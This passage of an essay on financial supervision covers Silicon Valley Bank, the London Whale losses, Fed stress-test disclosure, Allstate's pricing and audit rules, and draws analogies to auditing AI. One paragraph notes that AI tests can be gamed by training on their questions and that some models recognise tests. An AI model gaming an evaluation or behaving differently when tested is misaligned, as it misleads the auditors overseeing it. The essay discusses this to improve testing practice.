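Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review three days later. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), the reviewers were Federal Reserve staff who had not directly supervised the bank. They could read the whole supervisory record and internal messages, and interview colleagues. They finished in under seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve (2023) published their report along with more than two dozen confidential documents, including letters to the bank and examination results. It explained in *Silicon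 Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* that the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality in such an exceptional case.

Examiners had issued 54 findings to the bank and its parent company since 2019, according to the chapter on Federal Reserve supervision, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022, triple the average for similar banks. But the Federal Reserve and its San Francisco branch didn't lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023). At a meeting in January 2023, staff noted a coming downgrade for interest-rate risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* chapter, but the bank failed before the downgrade took effect.

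Accounts differ on why the supervisors were so slow. Barr's team blamed the bank's managers first, but also the supervisors, weaker rules, and a shift in policy that made supervisors less assertive. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, highlights passages about staff who felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. The inspector general was harder on the supervisory staff and did not blame the change in culture, a difference that the law firm Davis Polk considers important. In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a critic of the Federal Reserve argued that examiners had issued many warnings without ranking them, and that too few concerned the financial risks that caused the bank to fail.

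Because the letters are public, readers can check these explanations against them. In one letter, for instance, examiners called the bank's management "reactive". The review's chapter on *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concludes that the concerns in that letter could have led examiners to consider a lower management rating. However, the Federal Reserve was reviewing itself, and it chose which documents to release.

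A second review began in 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* announces that an outside firm, Starling, will lead it, and describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope. In a June letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned this review's independence too, objecting that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, whose policies are among the suspected causes of the failures. A July letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) asked the inspector general to consider whether the new review was a waste of money.

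### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of surplus deposits, made the trades. Rival traders called Bruno Iksil, who worked for the office in London, the London Whale because his positions were so large. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained internal messages from the bank and the OCC and published its account in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). JPMorgan had the full protection of the secrecy rules and dozens of examiners on its premises, so if secrecy helps examiners get information from banks, it should have done so there.

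The bank measured the office's risk partly by value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR at 95% is the loss *v* that a portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 20, so P(*L* > *v*) = 5%, where *L* is the day's loss. If daily results follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, *v* is about 1.645σ. A portfolio with a σ of $80 million has a VaR of about $132 million. VaR does not measure how far a loss could exceed that amount.

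In mid-January 2012 the derivatives pushed the whole bank above its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Instead of cutting the positions, managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million and hurried through a new VaR model for the derivatives. The bank's own model reviewers approved it after limited back-testing. Between 27 and 30 January the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million because the bank had changed how it measured risk.

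Staff ran the new model in spreadsheets, copying in data by hand, and at least one formula was wrong. JPMorgan's internal task force reported in 2013 that the spreadsheet divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the designer had meant to use their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 104, dividing the change of 4 by the average, 102, gives the correct result of 3.9%, while dividing by the sum, 204, gives 2.0%. The error halves each calculated change, which makes the market appear less volatile than it is. The task force could not determine how much of the fall in VaR came from this mistake.

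The traders then added to their positions. The subcommittee's account lets readers compare what was happening with the information the OCC's examiners had.

| Period in 2012 | At the bank | What the OCC had |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-January | VaR above the bank-wide limit | Notice of the breaches |
| Late January | New model halves the office's VaR | Notice of a new model; word that the bank planned to shrink the portfolio |
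| January to March | Portfolio grows from $51 billion to $157 billion and loses $719 million | Routine reports without separate figures for the portfolio; some monthly reports missing |
| April | Newspapers report on the "whale" | Assurances, and figures that lumped the portfolio in with others |

The portfolio sizes are notional amounts, the sums on which the contracts were based, and are much larger than what the bank could expect to lose. Even the $719 million understated the loss, because traders had begun to value their positions at overly favorable prices. The bank later added $660 million to its first-quarter loss. It lost another $4.4 billion from April to June.

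The subcommittee blamed both JPMorgan and the OCC. JPMorgan had left the portfolio out of routine reports, failed to tell the OCC when it tripled, and answered questions with general reassurance. The OCC had not investigated when the bank's investment office breached risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Its examiners didn't notice when some monthly reports stopped arriving. They didn't question a model that sharply cut the measured risk, and at first they accepted the bank's word that the press was exaggerating.

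Comparing the portfolio's daily losses with its reported VaR might have exposed the problem. If the true σ was still $80 million while the bank reported a VaR of $66 million, losses should have exceeded VaR on about one day in five instead of one in 20. An examiner could have spotted that within a few weeks, but only with honest daily profit and loss figures for this portfolio. The OCC had the power to demand those figures but had not asked for them, and the favorable prices the traders assigned to their positions would have hidden part of the problem anyway.

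On 10 May the bank disclosed a $2 billion loss and went back to its old model. It also revised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Public enforcement orders followed in 2013, along with fines of about $920 million from four American and British regulators. The orders covered the bank's failings. The public learned about the OCC's failings in this detail because the agencies' secrecy rules do not bind Congress.

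### Whether secrecy buys candour

In its 2026 proposal, the OCC argues for less secrecy but still defends it on two grounds. It says that banks and examiners will speak openly only if they trust that their words will stay private, and that news of a bank's weaknesses could drive away its customers, perhaps all at once.

Subpoena power is a poor replacement for candour, because examiners can only demand what they know about. The OCC could have had every figure for JPMorgan's derivatives in January 2012 if it had understood that they mattered, and the people who could have told it this were bank employees. Anything that makes bankers more willing to volunteer a problem is therefore valuable.

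Secrecy didn't make JPMorgan open with its examiners. One case can't show what would have happened under looser rules, and bankers who expected publication might have told examiners even less or written less down. But banks also have reasons to keep information from the examiners themselves, who can restrict a bank's trading, lower its rating or start an enforcement case, and confidentiality doesn't remove those reasons. In 2010, when OCC examiners asked the Chief Investment Office to document its investment decisions better, its head, Ina Drew, objected strongly that senior managers already knew what was going on. Her objection was to control by the OCC and had nothing to do with leaks.

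Publishing examiners' findings could start a bank run, but the danger can be exaggerated. Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, almost as much as its $16 billion of equity, yet most depositors did nothing until March 2023. A regulator's warning is more frightening than a bad number in an accounting note, however, so publishing the 31 open findings might well have started the run earlier. The publication of findings about JPMorgan is only weak evidence that publication is safe, because a bank that still earned $21 billion in 2012 could survive the embarrassment.

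The bank-run argument for secrecy applies mostly to banks. Each depositor who leaves makes the bank weaker for those who stay, so depositors have a reason to leave first. Customers who leave an AI company do not make its model more dangerous for anyone else. The argument that secrecy encourages candour applies much better to AI companies, because their staff also know about problems that an evaluator would not think to ask about.

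Secrecy has these benefits, but critics complain that it also protects supervisors from blame. *Banker's Thumb*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta's history of bank supervision, contrasts the feared examiner of O. Henry's fiction with examiners' modern reputation for helping banks take excessive risks before 2008. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank cites a study by its inspector general of 35 bank failures between 2009 and 2011. In many of them, examiners had identified the main risks but failed to make the bank's directors act in time. The same problem recurred at Silicon Valley Bank 12 years later, after most of the letters in the earlier cases had remained unpublished.

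Critics on opposite sides make this complaint. Bowman thinks confidentiality can shield "abusive supervisory behaviors", meaning examiners who bully banks over trivial matters. Bowman's opponents worry about examiners who are too lenient. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Gallego, Colleagues Push Fed Vice Chair Bowman on Troubling Leadership* cites reports that Bowman may have pressed or removed examiners after bank executives complained about them. Outsiders can't settle either charge while the examiners' letters are confidential.

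An examiner's work would be easier to judge if the agencies released it while the people responsible were still in their jobs. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisory letters came out seven weeks after it failed. For a national bank that stays open, the OCC proposes to wait 25 years before releasing such records. Such a bank could have 31 unresolved warnings today, and its depositors would not know unless the OCC issued a formal order or used its old power to publish an examination.

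## Financial models that the public can read

US bank supervisors keep their letters to banks secret, but the Federal Reserve now publishes the models it uses to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession. State insurance regulators let the public read many of the pricing plans insurers file, sometimes including the model behind the prices. Outsiders can check these models themselves instead of relying on an auditor. However, the banks being tested can also study the Federal Reserve's models, and insurers often label the most useful parts of their filings trade secrets.

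### How the stress test sets a bank's capital

American regulators first ran a stress test on the largest banks in 2009, during the financial crisis. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes that test as an ad hoc attempt to restore confidence in the banks. The test is now annual and determines part of the capital that each large bank must have. Capital is the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

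Federal Reserve staff first write a scenario, lasting a little over two years, in which unemployment rises to at least 10% and interest rates and the prices of houses, offices and shares fall. They then put each bank's data into a set of models. For many kinds of loan, the projected loss is the chance of default, times the share of a defaulted loan that the bank fails to recover, times the amount owed. If $10 billion of mortgages have a 6% chance of default in the scenario and the bank would lose 40% of each defaulted loan, the projected loss is 0.06 × 0.40 × $10 billion, or $240 million. Other models project the bank's income, and staff use the projected losses and income to estimate how far its capital would fall.

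Regulators measure capital as a percentage of the bank's assets, with safer assets counting for less. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026), a policy note by Juan Matias De Lucchi, gives the formula for the "stress capital buffer" that a bank needs on top of its other requirements:

buffer = max(*d* + *v*, 2.5%)

Here *d* is the largest projected fall in the bank's capital ratio and *v* is a year of dividends, both in percentage points. Take a bank with $400 billion of weighted assets and dividends worth 0.4 points. If *d* is 2.8, the buffer is 3.2%, or $12.8 billion. If *d* is 1.6, *d* + *v* is 2.0%, so the 2.5% floor applies and the buffer is $10 billion. The projected fall for the tested banks was 2.8 points in 2024 and 1.6 in 2026. A change to a few equations can therefore free billions of dollars for a bank to lend or pay to its shareholders.

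### Why the models stayed partly secret

For years the Federal Reserve Board published its stress test scenarios and results but only partial descriptions of the models. In 2019 it added more detail, including sample loss rates for groups of loans, but still held back the full models. It explained in a policy statement that it feared banks would use them to change their business in ways that improved their results without making them safer.

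Suppose the mortgage model has no variable for how steady a borrower's income is. A bank that reads the equations could replace its $10 billion of mortgages with loans to people with irregular incomes, at higher interest rates. The projected loss would still be $240 million, but the real loss in a recession might be $500 million. An academic reading the same equations could spot the missing variable and tell the Board.

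The Board also worried that banks would copy its models and stop developing their own. The banks would then miss the same risks as the Board's models, buy the assets that fared best in them, and all try to sell those assets at once in a crisis.

Banks complained that their requirements jumped from year to year and that they couldn't see why. Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, agreed. ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her criticism of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" and the lack of any meaningful way to appeal. Federal agencies must generally publish binding rules in draft and consider comments on them. The banks' trade groups argued that this legal duty covered the models and scenarios because the test produces binding requirements.

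On 23 December 2024 the Board announced that it would soon seek comment on major changes, citing the "evolving legal landscape". The trade groups sued the next day. To pause the case, the Board said it would disclose its models and invite comments on scenarios and important model changes, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2025). The pause left unresolved whether the old secrecy had been lawful. Bowman regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", in a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

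### What the Board opened up

| Date | What the Board did or plans to do |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Published its models and the 2026 scenarios for comment |
| February 2026 | Settled the scenarios; froze banks' buffers until 2027 |
| June 2026 | Published test results, mostly using the 2025 models |
| September 2026 | Adopted the final rules |
| 2027 | Calculate new buffers with models that take account of comments |
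| 2028 | Start averaging each bank's results over two years |

The published documents give the models' equations, variables and assumptions, and the reasons for choosing them. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Tests 2026* page has them to download, with a guide to the model used to produce the scenarios and a list of changes from the previous year. Outsiders can check how the Board calculates a loss, but they can't check the inputs or rerun the test on a particular bank, because the detailed loan data that banks submit remain confidential.

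*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board adopted the final rules by six votes to one. The Board will invite comments every year on the scenarios and important changes to the models. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market crashes, and the larger of each bank's two losses will count. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report by Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says the Board expects requirements to vary about half as much from year to year, with no material change in their overall level. The Board also asked for comments on its model of banks' fees and other non-interest income, which it wants to make better suited to different kinds of bank.

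The timing of publication affects how easily banks can game a scenario. The Board published its draft scenarios for 2026 in October 2025, but the test started from banks' balance sheets on 31 December, so banks had two months to rearrange their assets. The Board proposed moving the starting date to 30 September in later years. The proposed deadline for publishing draft scenarios is 15 October (KPMG, 2025), which would be too late for banks to adjust. This would protect only the scenarios, because the models change slowly and banks can study them all year.

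### Whether banks game the test

Barr cast the only vote against the proposals in October 2025 and against the final rules in September 2026. He predicted "overly optimistic projections" because he expected banks to game the test and the Board to choose less cautious models.

Commenters have a reason to push in that direction. Six business groups sent a comment letter published by SIFMA (2026), including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, which had both joined the lawsuit. Depositors and taxpayers would benefit from safer banks, but they are unlikely to read long documents full of equations. The Board received only five comments on the 2026 scenarios, though they expressed a range of views, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*.

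Supporters expect public comments to improve the stress test. According to a statement of support published by the Federal Reserve (2025), openness would build confidence in the test's fairness and help the Board improve its models. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms*, reports that two provisions of the final framework came from public comments. The Board therefore acted on some comments, but this doesn't show that the test became more accurate.

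There is some evidence that banks gamed earlier tests. Marcia Cornett and colleagues, in *An Examination of Bank Behavior around Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2020), found that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the test's starting quarter, then reversed the increase in the next. Banks need only the date to do this, so hiding the models does not prevent it.

In *Modeling Your Stress Away* (2018), Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs examined the European tests of 2014 and 2016, in which banks calculate their own losses using scenarios and rules that regulators supply. They worked out how much each bank's losses would have risen under the 2016 scenario if its models had stayed the same. The banks facing the largest increases also made the model changes that cut their losses the most. This is good evidence that banks will manipulate a test when they can.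 But European banks controlled the models, whereas American banks can only read the Federal Reserve's models and adjust their own business to suit them.

Secrecy may also have achieved less than the Board hoped. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala's *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (2016) found that projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated for banks that took both. If a bank can predict its result from the previous year's, it can learn a good deal about the test without seeing the equations behind it.

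Barr's other objection is that public comment will make the test stagnate. The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that guarantee American mortgages, is a worrying precedent. Their regulator published its model in a formal rule in 2001. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen, in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), found that the regulator never re-estimated the model while the rule was in force, although mortgage lending changed greatly, and that it assumed too small a fall in house prices. Both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. A regulator can update a published model, but it will be tempted not to if each update needs a long public procedure.

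Barr thought the Board's decision to freeze buffers until 2027 already showed this happening. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Barr, 2026), he argued for using the 2026 results, which reflected banks' latest risks. The Board preferred to wait for models that accounted for public comments. One year's delay is weak evidence of lasting stagnation, and the new rules do require a new round of comments every year.

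In a policy note, De Lucchi used the published scenario to criticize the Federal Reserve's stress test. He objects that the Federal Reserve assumes it will cut interest rates whenever unemployment rises. Banks are therefore never tested against a recession in which rates stay high, though high rates caused the bond losses that helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank. He thinks the projected fall in capital shrank to 1.6 points because high rates had raised banks' projected income while the test missed much of the harm. The new openness can't explain much of the smaller fall, because the Board mostly used the 2025 models in the 2026 test (Federal Reserve, 2026).

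Some critics would separate the test from capital requirements, which would remove the main reason for gaming it. PwC reports that Barr suggested fixed buffers for all banks, with extra capital for particular firms where necessary. According to Bao, Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, wants supervisors to use the test flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Banks would then gain less by tuning their balance sheets to the test, but a bad result would no longer automatically force them to raise capital.

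### What insurers file with the states

A car insurer's prices also come from a model. Most states require insurers to file their prices and the reasons for them with a regulator, who checks that the prices are not excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In insurance law, unfair discrimination usually means charging different prices to people who cost the same to insure.

A typical pricing model starts with a base price and multiplies it by a factor for each of the customer's characteristics. If the base is $600, the factor for a young driver is 1.3 and the factor for low mileage is 0.9, the price is 600 × 1.3 × 0.9, or $702. Insurers often estimate the factors from past claims with a generalised linear model, which has the form ln(expected cost) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …, where each *x* is a characteristic of the customer and each *b* is a number fitted to the data. Raising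 *e* to the power of both sides turns the sum into a product of factors.

State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Its white paper *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2021) suggests what information a regulator should request about such a model. Some items are needed to start a review, and others are worth requesting only if doubts remain.

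| Subject | What the regulator may request | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Definition of each, and why it should affect claims | A variable that stands in for race or income |
| Data | Sources, years, corrections, treatment of gaps | Past customers who differ from present ones |
| Fitted numbers | Each factor and its margin of error | A factor that rests on chance |
| Validation | Predictions against claims not used to build the model | A model that fits only its own data |
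| Effect on customers | Spread of price changes, and the variables behind the largest | Similar customers treated differently |

The white paper also recommends that regulators get a way to calculate an individual customer's price, so they can change one detail and see how the price changes, much as a bank's validator would. Later appendices adapt the questions to newer methods such as decision trees.

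The NAIC has since turned to AI in general. Under its 2023 model bulletin, which about half of the states had adopted by 2025, insurers should have a written programme for managing their AI systems, including those they buy. In 2025 regulators drafted an evaluation tool with questions about how widely an insurer uses AI, how it controls the risks, which systems could do the most harm, and what data went into them. About a dozen states agreed to try it during 2026. Regulators can use it to examine systems that an insurer would not normally describe in a rate filing, such as one that flags suspicious claims.

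Outside vendors make this work harder. An insurer that buys a risk score may not know how the vendor calculates it, and state regulators usually supervise the insurer but not the vendor. In late 2025, an NAIC working group proposed that vendors of data and models register with the states so regulators could question them directly. Federal bank regulators already have similar power over companies that perform services for banks.

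Since the 1990s, a Florida state commission has reviewed the computer models that insurers get from vendors to estimate hurricane losses. The vendors publish long technical submissions, so the public can read how they say their models work. A team of specialists also visits the vendors to inspect the proprietary parts and can check whether the code matches those descriptions.

### What the public can see in a filing

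Many states post insurers' filings in an online database, but the states differ on how much of a model to include. Insurers and vendors argue that a competitor could copy variables and factors that took years of claims data to find. A regulator may therefore receive the full model while the public gets a list of prices without the supporting pages. Some vendors send the model directly to the regulator, and the insurers that use it never see it. California is stricter with insurers, because a 1988 ballot measure requires the rate information they give the state's commissioner to be public.

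A driver who can read only the price list can calculate the bill but can't tell whether the data justify it. Regulators can check whether they do, but outsiders have trouble judging how well the regulators checked. In one exception, in Maryland, journalists had enough information to do their own analysis.

### Allstate's Maryland filing

In filings from 2013 and 2014, Allstate told Maryland's insurance regulator that its prices for nearly all of its 93,000 car-insurance customers there were out of date. One man who should have been paying $3,750 every six months was paying more than $7,500. Allstate planned to move customers towards their new prices gradually, using a "retention model" to decide how far each would move at first. It said it wanted to avoid sudden increases that would make customers cancel. The Markup (2020), a non-profit news organisation, reports that after the regulator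 asked questions, Allstate submitted thousands of pages, which included the effect on each customer.

The Markup and the consumer group Consumer Reports found the documents in Maryland's public database. They extracted the data from PDF tables and analysed it with a decision tree, a method that looks for the yes-or-no questions that best separate customers with different outcomes. The Markup published its code and data so readers could repeat the analysis.

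Allstate customers with expensive policies faced increases of up to 20%, while those with cheaper policies faced at most about 5%, as reporter Aaron Sankin told Marketplace (2020). Suppose two customers present the same risk and should each be charged $2,500 for six months. If one pays $2,000 now, a 20% increase would bring the bill to $2,400. If the other pays $1,200, the 5.02% cap would limit the new bill to about $1,260. The first customer gets the larger increase even though the second is much further below the right price. Allstate also calculated that tens of thousands of customers should get price cuts, but they would have received very little of the reduction. The journalists called the result a "suckers list" of people who were already paying a lot.

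The largest increases would have gone disproportionately to men, people aged 41 to 62, and residents of areas where more than 75% of people were not white, according to The Markup (2020). This does not show that Allstate used race or age to set the increases. People aged 41 to 62, for example, were probably overrepresented because they already paid the highest median price.

The reporters sent Allstate their analysis before publication. The company replied with a brief general defence of its pricing and raised no specific objection to the statistics. Its earlier explanation to the regulator deserves some weight, because an insurer can reasonably want to avoid sudden price rises. But that doesn't explain why customers who were due a cut should wait for it, or why those with the biggest bills should face the biggest percentage increases.

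Maryland had rejected the plan years before the journalists read it, so their work did not protect the customers in the data. The work was more relevant to the ten states that, according to Consumer Reports (2020), had allowed Allstate to use a retention model. The models in those states could have worked differently, and The Markup's *Allstate's Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020) acknowledges that the reporters could not be certain customers elsewhere would be affected. To find out, they would have needed similar tables from those states.

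Policyholders in Texas cited the analysis when they sued Allstate two months later, according to The Markup's *Texas Drivers Sue Allstate over Secret "Suckers List"* (2020). An earlier, separate case in California produced documents alleging that Allstate had overcharged loyal customers there by $1 billion. The two sides had just agreed to try mediation when The Markup (2022) reported on the case.

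### Publishing a test and publishing a model

Maryland's regulator judged Allstate's plan against state law and the company's own claims data. Allstate already knew its model, so publishing it could not help the company pass that review. The risk was that a rival might copy the model. Customers could also respond to a published pricing model, for example by driving less or by lying about their mileage. Insurers want people to drive less, and they can check mileage.

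Because the Federal Reserve Board's models are the test that banks must pass, publishing them can do harm as well as good. The harm depends on how well the models measure risk. A bank that improves its result by selling loans that are likely to default becomes safer, but one that moves into loans whose risk the models miss becomes more dangerous while appearing safer. Outside critics can help the Board close such gaps, but only if it updates the models faster than banks find new gaps.

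Tests of AI models are easier to spoil in this way, because a few hundred questions represent a wide range of possible requests and a company can train its model on those questions. Some models can also recognise a test that nobody has published. An auditor can reduce the first problem by publishing the scoring method early, releasing the questions only after the test is over, and writing new questions for the next test. The Federal Reserve similarly proposes to publish scenarios after the date that fixes banks' balance sheets.

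The Allstate tables suggest another kind of disclosure. The journalists found the pattern by comparing customers and prices, without the company's code. An AI auditor could publish a large set of harmless prompts with a model's answers, and let outsiders search for patterns the auditor had missed. Outsiders would learn little about rare or dangerous behaviour, because an auditor often cannot safely publish those answers.

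## What auditors of company accounts see and publish

The contracts, invoices and loan files behind a company's accounts are private, so shareholders can't check the accounts the way journalists checked Allstate's prices. US law requires listed companies to hire an outside accounting firm to examine this evidence and publish its conclusion. The firm's working papers, which record what it examined and found, are not public.

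Congress rebuilt this system in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that writes auditing standards and inspects audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

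### How auditors get the evidence

Private auditors depend on the company to show them its records, because they can't question its officers under oath as a bank examiner can. They count goods in the warehouse, ask customers to confirm what they owe, and trace recorded sales back to invoices. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes it illegal for directors and officers to mislead or pressure auditors.

At the end of the audit, managers sign a letter confirming that they believe the accounts are fair and that they have made all financial records and related data available, according to an archived PCAOB standard. They may leave trivial matters out of some of these statements, but the PCAOB's *AI 28 ARM Amendment* (AI here stands for "auditing interpretation") does not allow this in the statement about records.

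A dishonest manager can sign the letter even if files are missing, so a signature is weak evidence that the files are complete. A refusal to sign is more informative. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment*, a refusal rules out a clean opinion, and the auditor will ordinarily have grounds to give no opinion or to withdraw.

AI 28 concerns companies that wanted to keep papers showing where their tax position was weak from their auditors, because they understandably feared that the tax authorities would get hold of them. But an auditor needs such evidence to judge whether the company has set aside enough for tax. Without it, the auditor may be unable to give a clean opinion, however good the company's reason for withholding it. For legal advice, auditors usually compromise by sending the company's lawyers narrow questions about lawsuits and claims, to protect the attorney-client privilege.

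### Testing a bank's loan losses

Many figures in company accounts are estimates, and some come from models. A bank, for example, has to set money aside for the losses it expects on loans it has made. This sum, the loan-loss allowance, reduces the bank's reported profit, so managers may be tempted to keep it low.

The invented bank in the scorecard example made 5,000 loans to borrowers in bands A and B. The card forecast that 3.6% of them would default, at a loss of $5,000 each:

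allowance = 5,000 × 0.036 × $5,000 = $900,000

The PCAOB's auditing standard *AS 2501* gives auditors three ways to test an estimate like this, alone or in combination. One is to examine how the company produced it. The auditor tests the data, checks that the method suits the purpose, and judges the main assumptions, especially those that managers could skew or that strongly affect the result. At this bank, the auditor would find that the card's data came only from branches, although 500 borrowers in band B had applied through the website. The auditor would also ask how sensitive the allowance is to the default rate. If the rate were one percentage point higher, the bank would need another $250,000.

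The auditor can also make a separate estimate. The credit bureau's model predicted that 5% of the borrowers would default, which gives an allowance of $1.25 million, $350,000 more than the bank's. The auditor needs a sound reason to trust the bureau's figure before using it to challenge the bank's estimate.

The remaining method is to look at what happened after the end of the year. If the accounts run to 31 December and the auditor signs in late February, the auditor has almost two months of new payments to study. If many website borrowers miss a payment in January, their loans were probably weak in December. But if a local factory closes in January and its workers stop paying, the missed payments show little about how sound the loans were in December.

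To make a separate estimate or check later payments, the auditor needs the loan records but not the scorecard's code. A $350,000 gap matters if it would affect a reasonable investor's judgement, a test accountants call materiality. A common rule of thumb sets the threshold at 5% of pre-tax profit. If the bank earned $5 million before tax, the threshold would be $250,000, so the auditor would ask the bank to raise its allowance.

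An auditor has a narrower task than the bank's validator. The validator checks whether the bank can safely lend with the card, while the auditor can accept the accounts even if the card is poor, as long as the bank adds enough to the allowance to make up for it. Auditors have often struggled even with this task. According to Compliance Week, PCAOB inspectors frequently criticised their work on estimates, which prompted the board to write AS 2501.

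### What the public reads

After most audits, the audit firm publishes an unqualified, or clean, opinion stating that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's finances. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the report also states that the auditor planned the work to obtain "reasonable assurance", which is less than certainty, and gives the year the firm began auditing the company. Until a few years ago, readers learned almost nothing else about the audit.

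Auditors of many listed companies must now also describe critical audit matters. These are subjects that the auditor discussed, or should have discussed, with the directors on the company's audit committee. Each one concerns a material part of the accounts and required "especially challenging, subjective, or complex" judgement. The auditor explains why each one was difficult and how the audit dealt with it.

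The auditor normally doesn't have to reveal anything the company hasn't published, unless readers need it to understand why the matter was critical or what the auditor did about it. In the invented bank's case, the auditor could write that the allowance was hard to judge because many borrowers had applied through a new website, even if the bank had never said so. The auditor wouldn't have to reveal the points on the scorecard.

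KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts two weeks before the bank failed. It listed the loan-loss allowance as a critical audit matter, but not the bonds whose losses started the run. Critical audit matters are the parts of an audit that were difficult, so leaving out the bonds fits the definition, since they had market prices and the accounts already showed their unrealised losses. The list can therefore leave out a company's greatest danger if that danger is easy to audit.

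Longer reports may also have little effect on readers. *Consequences of Adopting an Expanded Auditor's Report in the United Kingdom* (2018), by Elizabeth Gutierrez and colleagues, studied a similar British reform and found no significant change in how investors reacted to the reports, in audit fees or in audit quality.

### When the company withholds evidence

An auditor who can't give a clean opinion has three other kinds to choose from under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*.

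| Opinion | Auditor's conclusion | Possible cause at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for one matter | Some loan records are missing |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | The allowance is far too low and the bank won't raise it |
| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | The bank won't let the auditor see the loan files |

Missing loan records are an example of a scope limitation, a restriction that kept an auditor from evidence needed for a conclusion. An accident, such as a fire in an archive, can cause one. If the company itself imposes a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The limitation isn't significant if the auditor can get satisfactory evidence another way, according to the PCAOB's *AI 23*. Uncertainty about the future isn't a scope limitation either. Nobody can know in December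 how many borrowers will default next year, so the auditor can accept a well-supported estimate. But if the bank has payment records for its website borrowers and refuses to share them, it has limited the scope of the audit.

The PCAOB also regulates the wording, so that companies can't hide the problem. A qualified opinion must contain "except" or "exception", because the board considers phrases such as "subject to" too weak. The auditor must explain the limitation in the audit report and can't leave that to the company's notes. (An AI auditor likewise explains omissions itself in a redaction statement, which says what kind of material is missing from a report and whether the conclusions depend on it.) In a disclaimer, the auditor must not list the checks it performed, since a long list could make readers overlook the missing opinion. An auditor who already knows that the accounts are materially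 wrong can't use a disclaimer to avoid saying so.

These rules give the auditor leverage because the SEC doesn't accept annual accounts with a disclaimer, or with a qualification for missing evidence. A company that files such accounts has in effect not filed, so its stock exchange may delist it and its lenders may demand repayment. The auditor doesn't have to prove that the withheld files contain anything bad. For managers, keeping the files private is rarely worth these risks.

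An auditor can also resign. Ernst & Young resigned from its audit of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, in October 2024 because it could no longer rely on what the managers and the audit committee told it. Companies must report an auditor's resignation within four business days, along with any recent disagreements with the auditor. Super Micro's shares fell by about a third on the day it reported the resignation. A special committee of the company's board later reported finding no misconduct, and the new auditor, BDO, gave the accounts a clean opinion in February 2025.

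Auditors can make this threat only over evidence they know to ask for, and carrying it out usually means losing the client. Outsiders also can't tell how often the threat works, because a clean opinion looks the same whether the company handed over everything at once, gave in after an argument, or persuaded the auditor to stop asking.

### Who checks the auditors

The PCAOB's inspectors can see audit records that shareholders can't. They choose some of a firm's finished audits, read parts of the working papers and question the staff who did the work. They inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least once every three years. In 2025 they inspected 143 firms and parts of 780 audits (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*).

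The PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection of a firm that audits listed companies. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, writes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) that no other US regulator with inspection powers has such a duty. Part I.A of each report describes audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, though the accounts may still have been right. The report doesn't name the companies, so shareholders can't tell whether their own company's audit was one of those described.

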